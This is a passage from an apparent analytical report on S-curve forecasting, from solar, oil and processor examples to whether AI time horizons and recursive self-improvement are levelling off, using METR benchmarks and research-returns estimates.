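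The IEA's main scenarios assumed only policies that governments had already adopted or announced, so they were not quite predictions. Governments kept adding policies. Solar panels also became cheaper as factories made more of them, and lower prices increased sales. The projections underestimated this positive feedback.

Solar installations may finally be levelling off. The IEA expects the world to install 547 gigawatts in 2026, down from 634 in 2025, as Øvrebø (2026) reports in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*. This would be the first fall in more than a decade. Growth in 2025 was 12 per cent, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026).

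The main cause is a policy change in China, which accounted for more than 60 per cent of new capacity in 2025. Solar and wind producers there now have to sell their power on the open market, at much lower prices than before. Solar's growth has also slowed its further expansion, because panels in several large markets now produce so much power at certain hours that prices fall and operators have to switch some of them off.

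Even specialists had little warning. In August, the research firm BloombergNEF expected 649 gigawatts of new solar in 2026, but by the end of November it had cut its forecast to 556. The earlier growth curve contained no information about Chinese electricity pricing.

Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, reports that the IEA now forecasts about 3,600 gigawatts of new solar between 2026 and 2031, or roughly 600 gigawatts a year, close to the 2025 level. If the forecast is right, annual installations have reached a plateau and total capacity is only around its inflection point.

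### Oil

In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that US oil production would peak around 1970, and it did. He started from estimates of how much oil the country could ever produce, 150 to 200 billion barrels, rather than inferring the ceiling from the growth in production. He then drew a bell-shaped curve with that total as the area under it. The higher estimate gave the correct date, although actual production at the peak was about 17 per cent above his curve. By 2008 production had fallen by almost half.

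Companies then combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which let them extract oil from shale at a profit. In 2018, US production passed its 1970 record of 9.6 million barrels a day, and it has since exceeded 13 million. Hubbert's forecast was a good guide to what the older methods could produce, and it was useful for almost 40 years after the peak.

Hubbert's forecast for the world was much less successful. Sandberg and colleagues report that he expected global production to peak between 1985 and 2000, and that others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, while production has kept rising. These forecasters had plenty of data and a sound reason to expect a peak, because oil is finite. But the amount worth extracting grows when prices rise or methods improve. Geologists had explored the United States more thoroughly than almost anywhere else by 1956, which probably explains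 why his estimate was better there.

### Covid-19

Curves fitted in retrospect to the first Chinese outbreaks matched them well, but forecasts made during the pandemic were not accurate. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 paper that predicted a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide. The recorded total passed that figure within weeks and was more than ten times as high by the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote.

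Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) argue in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast* that better data would not have solved the problem. They added lockdowns to the SIR model and fitted it to the Spanish epidemic. In their model, a lockdown makes infections decline only if it is strict enough. A weaker lockdown slows the growth without ending it. While growth is slowing, the data cannot show whether the lockdown is strict enough to end it.

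If infections grow by 1 per cent a day under the lockdown, they rise by 82 per cent in 60 days, whereas if they shrink by 1 per cent a day, they fall by 45 per cent. Those two growth rates are hard to tell apart in a few days of noisy case counts, but by day 60 the first epidemic is more than three times the size of the second.

Castro and colleagues found the same spread of outcomes when they used artificial data with no errors. They could forecast reliably a short way ahead, but beyond that the range of outcomes widened very quickly. They recommend giving probabilities for different outcomes instead of a date for the peak. Their result applies to processes held close to the threshold between growth and decline, as an epidemic is when people respond to it. Slowdowns in other processes may still be informative.

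### Aircraft and processors

Some forecasters have made the opposite mistake and failed to foresee a ceiling. In the 1960s the US Federal Aviation Administration expected a market for 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Congress stopped funding the American design in 1971, and only 14 Concordes entered airline service.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts how the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of technology, from propellers to jets, before it stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. The SR-71, an American spy plane, set the current record in 1976. Faster flight was physically possible, since a rocket plane had already flown at twice that speed in 1967. But supersonic flight used a great deal of fuel, many countries restricted it over land because of sonic booms, and nobody had a strong enough reason to pay for the next step.

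Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs per second, levelled off for a more physical reason. Intel's fastest chips went from 33 megahertz in 1990 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling about every two years. When Intel introduced the Pentium 4 in 2000, it expected the design to reach about 10 gigahertz. In 2004 it cancelled a 4-gigahertz version, and two decades later its fastest desktop chips could exceed 6 gigahertz only briefly.

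The problem was heat, which engineers had controlled for years by lowering the voltage as they shrank the transistors. By the early 2000s, they could not lower the voltage much further without too much current leaking through. In 2001, the Intel executive Pat Gelsinger had warned that, if the trend continued, chips would produce as much heat per unit area as a rocket nozzle by about 2010. Extrapolating heat showed that something would have to change, even though the speed trend gave little sign of trouble.

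### When one S-curve follows another

Computers kept improving after clock speeds stalled. Manufacturers fitted more transistors onto each chip and used them to build several processing cores that worked in parallel. Someone who said in 2004 that clock speeds were near their ceiling was right, but would have been wrong to conclude the same about computing power.

A series of S-curves can add up to a trend that shows no sign of levelling off. Suppose each new technology has a ceiling ten times as high as the last one's and reaches its inflection point ten years later. Performance then improves about tenfold per decade, or 26 per cent a year, even though every technology in the series levels off. The trend has a long plateau if one successor arrives ten years late, and it ends if no successor arrives.

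The statistician G. Udny Yule made a similar suggestion about populations in a 1925 address that Shulman reprints. He pointed out that a population whose growth rate is steadily rising cannot be following a single logistic curve. It might be moving from one growth cycle to another, as when a farming country begins to industrialise.

The idea that growth is a series of logistic curves can also explain too much. *Global population* describes an attempt to represent the history of world population this way, which required 36 pairs of parameters. A model with that many parameters can fit almost any past, but a good fit is little evidence of whether a 37th curve will follow. Such a series can stall, as it did in air travel, which went through several generations of engine and then went 50 years without a faster one.

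### The case for fitting S-curves

Theodore Modis, who estimates he has fitted at least 15,000 S-curves, thinks they can be useful if forecasters are careful. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), he argues that forecasters should look for something that multiplies, a limited niche for it to fill, and competition for that niche. Without all three, the data should already cover a large part of an S-curve and fit it well.

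In 1994, Modis and Alain Debecker fitted about 40,000 simulated curves to measure the likely errors in estimated ceilings. If the data cover about half of the fitted curve and each point is uncertain by about 10 per cent, the estimated ceiling should be within 20 per cent of the truth 95 per cent of the time, which would be accurate enough for many decisions.

Modis agrees that fitted ceilings tend to be too low. He tries several fits, usually giving more weight to recent data, and keeps the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 per cent too low ten years later. Critics treated this as a failure, but Modis replied that the error was within his stated range.

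Pearl and Reed's forecast is a harder test. The 1910 population was 47 per cent of their fitted ceiling, and the censuses they used were all within about 4 per cent of the curve. By Debecker and Modis's standard, the true ceiling should almost certainly have been between 158 and 237 million, but the US population passed 237 million in the mid-1980s.

The test shows that Debecker and Modis's error range allows only for noise around a logistic curve with a fixed ceiling, not for a ceiling that moves or a process that was never logistic. The range also depends on how much of the *fitted* curve the data cover. If the fit puts the ceiling too low, the data will seem to cover more of the curve than they do, and the range will be too narrow.

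Modis requires conditions to stay "natural", but he defines the term more strictly than Pearl and Reed did. For him, natural conditions include every type of event that occurred while the data were being collected. If competitors launched powerful new products during that period, a forecaster cannot blame a later error on another such launch.

Even this leaves room for argument about what counts as the same process. In 2007 Modis thought Microsoft's niche could well be half full. He favoured a forecast in which its revenue would peak and then decline, unless the company changed so much that it became a different "species". After inflation, Microsoft's revenue in 2025 was more than three times its 2007 level. Much of the growth came from cloud computing, so one could argue either that the forecast was wrong or that Microsoft had become a different species. A forecast of a ceiling is much easier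 to test if the forecaster says beforehand which changes would void it.

### What the better forecasts had in common

Hubbert's US forecast did well because he had an independent estimate of how much oil could be recovered. Gelsinger's forecast for processors had a similar basis, because engineers could calculate how much heat a faster chip would produce. Pearl and Reed had only the growth curve, which was enough to forecast population for 20 or 30 years but not to predict its ceiling. Knowing the mechanism is not always enough, though. Thompson and Whelpton's calculation depended on birth rates, which people can change much more easily than they can change how transistors leak current.

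The better forecasts were also narrow. Hubbert's forecast held for oil from conventional wells but not for oil in general, and the limit on clock speed did not limit computing as a whole. A narrow ceiling is easier to estimate because it leaves out most substitutes, but it may matter less because those substitutes can keep the wider process growing.

These conditions suggest that forecasts of a ceiling for AI will be most reliable when they cover a particular method, the supply of what it needs has been measured, and nobody finds a good substitute during the forecast period. Recursive self-improvement makes the last condition especially hard to meet, because finding better methods is part of the process. But aircraft designers were also looking for better methods, and the airspeed record still stopped rising.

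## Whether AI progress has already passed its inflection point

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that AI progress might already be levelling off. They fitted an S-curve to the performance of leading models and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025, eight months earlier. Newer models soon passed the curve's ceiling. The fit had technical weaknesses. Like every such forecast, it also depended on the choice of how to measure what AI can do.

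### How METR measures time horizons

The data came from METR, which measures AI models by their time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon can complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may finish them much faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits this curve to the results:

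p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is one, the model succeeds on 67 per cent of one-hour tasks, 33 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. This curve is also logistic, but it plots success against task length rather than progress over time, so it doesn't imply a limit on future horizons.

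METR originally found that AI time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It does not fit an S-curve to the trend because it has seen no slowdown, and data from the early part of an S-curve are only weak evidence of where the curve will level off.

### The S-curves of Ge and colleagues

Ge and colleagues used the 15 models that were at the frontier when released, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had written that an S-curve fitted to its data would have an inflection point far in the future. The inflection date of June 2025 contradicted this.

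Their second model tried to explain why progress might slow. It splits a model's ability into two parts. The base part comes mainly from training larger models on more data, and the reasoning part comes from training them to work through problems step by step, which OpenAI's o1-preview introduced in September 2024. The time horizon is then:

h = c × base × (1 + d × reasoning)

The constants c and d set the size of each contribution, and base and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time. Ge and colleagues multiply the two because reasoning is of little use without a capable base model. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for the base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. In their account, scaling drove progress until it became too expensive, reasoning then took over, and progress will level off unless there is another breakthrough of similar size.

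The paper also proves a theorem about a simplified model that multiplies together several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially at first, slows each time a curve flattens, and stops growing after the last one does. With three equal curves, the growth rate falls to two-thirds of its initial value, then to one-third, then to zero.

Ge and colleagues did not present any of this as a rigorous forecast. They wrote that their aim was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. Their own results show this fragility, since their estimate of the inflection point from the same 15 models was either June 2025 or June 2026, depending on the equation.

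### What the fit left out

The single S-curve was fitted by minimising squared errors in minutes, which gives the latest models nearly all the influence on the fit. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and GPT-5's was 137. A curve that doubled GPT-4's horizon to 8 minutes would add 16 to the total squared error, while one that missed GPT-5's by 10 per cent would add 188. METR instead minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so the GPT-4 error would count about 50 times as much as the GPT-5 error.

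Only three of the 15 models (Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) came out after the fitted inflection point, so the evidence that the curve had begun to flatten consisted of three data points.

Ge and colleagues compared several curves by their average squared error in the horizon:

| Curve | Errors the fit minimised | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Horizon in minutes | 27 |
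| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | Success on individual tasks | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithm of the horizon | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves | Success on individual tasks | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | Success on individual tasks | 2,875 |

The single S-curve scored best on the quantity it was designed to minimise. The last row shows that this comparison means little. The model in that row becomes METR's exponential if its reasoning term is set to zero, so it could have matched METR's score of 340 if it had been fitted to minimise the same quantity. It did eight times worse because it was fitted to something else. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for this reason, and that models with more parameters have an advantage when tested on the data used to fit them.

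The fit also omitted Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had already added to its chart in December 2025 with a horizon of about five hours, above the fitted curve's ceiling. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point, which the fit placed in June 2025. The curve was then still below the level GPT-5 would reach in August, so its ceiling was less than about four and a half hours.

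### The models that came next

METR published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, 11 days after the date on the paper. It later corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to about a quarter. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the corrected figure for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The lower bounds of both intervals are above the S-curve's ceiling.

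The intervals are so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. In January it had expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 (METR, 2026). When a model can do most of those, few tasks remain to measure how much better it is than its predecessor. METR considers measurements above 16 hours on this suite unreliable.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the paper first in its "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". That ranking is fair for the single S-curve but premature for the two-part model, whose forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026, so the spring results could not be used to distinguish the two.

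Results from the autumn could test the forecast plateau. Doubling every seven months from Opus 4.5's time horizon of five hours would have brought the frontier to about ten hours in July. If the base had mostly stopped improving, the reasoning part then had room for roughly one more doubling, to about 20 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements, using a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have horizons of about a working week, or 40 hours. The change of suite makes the comparison rough, but the forecast plateau had not appeared.

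The growth rate is stronger evidence against a logistic curve than any single model. On a logistic curve, doubling times only get longer, but METR's have become shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts them at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. The November figure was about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

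An acceleration like this is consistent with a series of S-curves, since the overall growth rate can rise when a new technology improves faster than the old one. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January update, attributes the recent pace of about tenfold a year to reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and training rewards their successes. Companies could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. The analysis therefore predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing. This explanation is testable and gives a better reason to expect a slowdown than the shape of a curve does. The slowdown had not arrived by November, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

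### Is an hour always an hour?

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this using METR's results for 26 models. It estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for AI and compared that with how long the task took people.

The difficulty of tasks rose fairly steadily with the time they took humans, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for this, their estimates predicted results on tasks held back from the fit better than a version of METR's method did, on all 12 scores they used.

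Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. Estimates for the strongest models barely changed. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

Their concern is more serious for the future. The longest tasks in METR's older suite took about 30 hours, and nobody knows how steeply difficulty rises with task length beyond that. If it hardly rises between 50 and 500 hours, time horizons could grow tenfold with little improvement in the models. If it rises very steeply, horizons could stall while models keep improving, and an S-curve fitted to the stall would show an inflection point caused by the choice of tasks.

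The human times are uncertain too. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with this uncertainty included. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too high or too low. So METR's data are a better guide to how fast horizons are growing than to how long they are. The growth rate could still be biased if METR recruited stronger professionals for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

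### Percentages, chess ratings and infinite horizons

A percentage score has to flatten because it cannot exceed 100. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The best score on its hardest tier, Tier 4, rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026. Since the score can now rise by only 2.4 points, a chart of it will show an almost perfect S-curve whether or not AI progress slows.

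Converting the scores to odds removes the ceiling. A model that solves 5 per cent of problems fails 19 times for each success, and one that solves 97.6 per cent succeeds about 41 times for each failure. The odds of success rose more than 700-fold in 14 months. But odds are no use once a model solves nearly every problem, because they then depend on the few it fails, some of which may contain mistakes.

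Chess shows the same ambiguity, though its ratings have no ceiling. In 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess programs to argue against a coming singularity. The best programs' Elo ratings, which are calculated from players' results against each other, had risen in roughly a straight line for decades, even though computers had become exponentially faster. Felten took this as a sign that exponential growth in the inputs to AI need not produce exponential growth in intelligence.

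However, the Elo scale is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, counting a draw as half a win, so each additional 120 points roughly doubles the odds. A program that gains 40 points a year improves linearly on the Elo scale, while its odds against a fixed opponent double every three years. Chess progress was linear in Elo points and exponential in odds, and it is impossible to tell from the games alone which is the better measure of intelligence.

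*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that this problem affects every claim that AI is improving exponentially or stalling. Such claims need a scale on which each step is the same size, as a degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature. AI has no such scale. A benchmark can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better.

Time horizons avoid the ceiling of a percentage score, but they have the opposite problem. They can become infinite while the model is still making mistakes. Suppose a model succeeds on 95 per cent of one-minute tasks, and later versions improve only on longer ones, so that b in METR's formula falls:

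| b | Success on one-minute tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 19 minutes |
| 0.5 | 95% | 6 hours |
| 0.25 | 95% | 2,200 hours, or about a year's work |
| 0 | 95% | Infinite |

In the last row, the model succeeds on 95 per cent of tasks of any length. Its time horizon is infinite because no task is long enough to bring its success rate down to one half. It need not be superhuman in general, or even competent outside the suite. A chart of its horizon would show a singularity in finite time, even though its success rate on month-long tasks would follow an S-curve that levels off at 95 per cent.

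Ord's mathematics of singularities applies to whatever quantity A stands for, so the meaning of a singularity depends on what A measures. If A is the odds of success and reaches infinity on a certain date, the probability of success merely reaches 100 per cent on that date.

Inflection points depend on the scale in the same way. The curve that Ge and colleagues fitted has an inflection point in June 2025 if horizons are plotted in minutes. The same curve has none on the logarithmic scale that METR usually uses, where it bends downwards from the beginning. The scale does not affect the dates on which models pass fixed thresholds, or whether progress has halted completely. If new models stop beating old ones on tasks that still have room for improvement, every sensible measure will level off.

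### What a slowdown would look like

A real slowdown should therefore appear on several measures that are far from their limits. Doubling times would lengthen on tasks hard enough to separate the best models. Models would take longer to move from one threshold chosen in advance to the next, such as from tasks that take a person a day to those that take a week, and then a month. New models would beat their predecessors by smaller margins at several companies and in more than one kind of work.

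Most of the late 2026 evidence suggests that AI progress has not yet passed its inflection point. In January, Cotra's median forecast was that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. It seems to have reached roughly 40 hours by November, although on a different suite of tasks. METR also estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but was unsure of the cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

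These results come mostly from tasks whose answers a computer can check, which are also the easiest to use in reinforcement learning. Models do much worse when success is a matter of judgement. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

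Poor results on one date do not show a slowdown, because the models may have been much worse a year earlier. Evidence about how quickly performance on real work is improving is scarcer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal tasks. At an 80 per cent success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

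Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat a 40-hour horizon as a week of ordinary research. It is weaker evidence of levelling off, because four months is a short period and growth can fall short of a forecast without having slowed. If OpenAI's internal horizon kept growing slowly for another year while scores on checkable tasks kept climbing, that would suggest AI progress had slowed in the kind of work that recursive self-improvement depends on, even as METR's main chart continued upwards.

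## Whether AI research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it

Researchers usually make the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work than the last. Economists who study recursive self-improvement most often propose these diminishing returns as the main thing that would slow it. But AI also supplies more research labour as it improves, so progress slows only if the work gets harder faster than the labour grows.

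### Jones's equation

The standard model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain technological progress in general. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI:

dA/dt = k L^a A^(1−b)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. L is the amount of research labour, and k is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra labour helps. If a is one, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if a is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If b is above zero, the growth rate of A falls steadily for a team of fixed size.

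Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If doubling their efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them, L rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with A gives, with a new constant k:

dA/dt = k A^(1+a−b)

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth from earlier, with p equal to 1 + a − b. Growth accelerates if p is above one, which means that a is greater than b, or equivalently that the returns to research, r = a/b, exceed one. When a is one, r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

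Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r for the exponent of A, which this report calls p. This report's r is a different quantity, though both have a threshold at one. When a is one, an r of 1.4 corresponds to a p of about 1.29.

### What the threshold means in practice

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, research gets harder faster than the number of researchers grows, and the doublings take two, three and then four and a half months. If each doubling instead takes only 50 per cent more papers than the last, research still gets harder, but the number of researchers grows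 faster, so the doublings get shorter and infinitely many would fit into eight months.

More generally, when a is one, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With an r of 0.7, that is 35 per cent longer. With an r of 1.4, it is 18 per cent shorter. If the first doubling takes a month, the totals are:

| Doublings | Growth in efficiency | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
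| 1 | 2-fold | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| 5 | 32-fold | 9.9 months | 5 months | 3.5 months |
| 10 | 1,000-fold | 4.5 years | 10 months | 4.8 months |
| 20 | 1 million-fold | 91 years | 20 months | 5.5 months |
| Infinitely many | – | Never | Never | 5.6 months |

The value of r has little effect on the first few doublings but a large effect on later ones. Even with an r of 0.7, efficiency grows 32-fold in the first ten months. Eth and Davidson think this might be roughly as fast as the best AI systems were already improving each year through better software, better chips and higher spending combined. A loop too weak to sustain itself could therefore still change a great deal before it slowed down.

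An r of exactly one would be a remarkable coincidence, but Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep growth close to the path it would produce by restricting research when it seemed too fast and relaxing the rules when it seemed too slow, much as governments did with lockdowns.

### Estimates of r

If research effort grows exponentially, Jones's equation implies that efficiency eventually grows r times as fast. Researchers can therefore estimate r from past data by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, a compromise between training efficiency, which doubled about every eight months, and running costs, which halved about every four. If so, r is above one if research effort takes longer than six months to double.

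For more careful estimates, they rely on work at Epoch AI, where Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho published an analysis in 2024. Its central estimates differ widely between fields:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

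Image recognition is probably the closest of these to modern AI research, but the 90 per cent range for its estimated r is 0.8 to 2.4. A preliminary analysis at Epoch suggested that r was at least as high for language models.

The range does not cover every source of error. Epoch used the number of researchers in a field to represent research effort, although their average ability may have changed. It also measured how efficiently models train, but the number of AI systems a company can use as researchers depends on how efficiently they run after training.

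Another problem is that researchers had more and more computing power for their experiments. If labour and computing contributed equally to past progress, holding computing fixed would halve a, and the estimate for image recognition would fall from 1.4 to 0.7. On the other hand, better software can make AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous, which would raise the estimate. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adjust for both effects and give a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that progress would accelerate after AI took over the research, but say that guesswork significantly influences their results.

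A company running millions of AI researchers might also get less from each one than these figures imply. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding more agents and computing power to a problem will produce more friction and repetition, and that progress will look closer to linear than exponential. In Jones's equation, *a* would then fall as *L* grows. Estimates of *r* from human research communities would be too high, because those communities were never that large.

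### Thorstad's objections

In 2024 the philosopher David Thorstad argued, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, that people who predict an intelligence explosion need strong evidence that growth could keep accelerating and have not provided it. One of his main objections is that good ideas get harder to find. He cites a study by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists that found it took 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as it had in the early 1970s.

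This is good evidence that b is above zero, but an explosion is impossible only if b is at least as large as a. Over the period Bloom and colleagues studied, chip density doubled roughly 20 times while research effort doubled just over four times, which gives an r of about five. If better chips had supplied the research labour in proportion to their density, progress would have accelerated despite diminishing returns.

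Chips are exceptional, however. The same study's figures for the whole US economy imply an r of only about a third. Economic history therefore has examples on both sides of the threshold, and it is unclear which AI research will resemble.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the quantities that produce it. Like Felten, he cites chess, but how fast chess skill appears to grow depends on the scale used. Jones's equation avoids this problem because it uses a measure of how much research AI can do, not a scale of intelligence. But it assumes that doubling efficiency is equivalent to doubling research labour. If doubling the number of AI researchers adds few new ideas, Thorstad's conclusion could be right even though chess ratings are poor evidence for it.

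### Naam's estimate that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which extends Jones's equation.

Their calculation uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 per cent. For growth to accelerate while staff and computing stay constant, a 1 per cent rise in A must increase dA/dt by more than 1 per cent. It can do so in two ways. There is a direct effect, 1 − b, which falls short of 1 per cent whenever improvements get harder to find. There is also an indirect effect, because greater efficiency makes AI more capable and more capable AI speeds up research. The size of the indirect effect is the product of those two elasticities:

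(effect of efficiency on capability) × (effect of capability on research speed) > b

If research labour is proportional to efficiency, the left-hand side equals *a* and the condition is the same as before. Writing the condition this way separates the two links in the loop, so researchers can measure each one and see which is weak.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that acceleration can sustain itself only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply a gain of about 9 per cent per point since the launch of coding agents. Productivity doubles about every five points at 15 per cent and about every eight at 9 per cent.

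By this calculation, the loop is too weak by a factor of about 1.7, compared with Naam's estimate of 5 to 10. With the same threshold, Naam's figure would mean that each point adds only about 1.5 to 3 per cent to productivity. The estimates probably differ mostly because they use different evidence about productivity, since Naam gives a lot of weight to OpenAI's internal data and argues that real research is much harder than benchmarks suggest.

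Both numbers are uncertain. In a July METR note, two researchers who co-wrote the paper call its calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They discuss several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. The paper also reports that the return has been rising. Naam accepts that he could be wrong and that better data are needed. He wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration, and METR reported some several weeks later.

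### Measurements of research labour at Anthropic

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence about how much AI adds to a leading company's research labour. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

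People often misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR experiment with open-source developers, AI slowed participants down by about 20 per cent on average, but they thought it had sped them up by about 20 per cent. METR also criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

One of Anthropic's tests measures how much each new model can speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3-fold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Because the starting code is the same each time, the test shows how fast AI is getting better at research, but not how fast the remaining research is getting harder.

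Another test examined judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, then asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's. It preferred the model's suggestion 51 per cent of the time for the best model in November 2025 and 64 per cent of the time for the best one in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor decision, these results do not show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, provided that the judge did not favour answers from models similar to itself.

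Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much total research output would rise if researchers produced eight times as much code. He assumed that they had spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI helped only with coding. In the simplest economic model, total output then rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.83.

Kwa's estimate stays between about 2.75 and 2.91 however well extra code can substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will have spent less time coding, leaving more for other research, so AI must have made each hour of coding far more productive to get eight times the output. The gain per hour must have been smaller if code is a good substitute, because researchers will have spent more time coding. The estimate fell to between 2.3 and 2.7 when Kwa allowed for AI helping less with the most important code.

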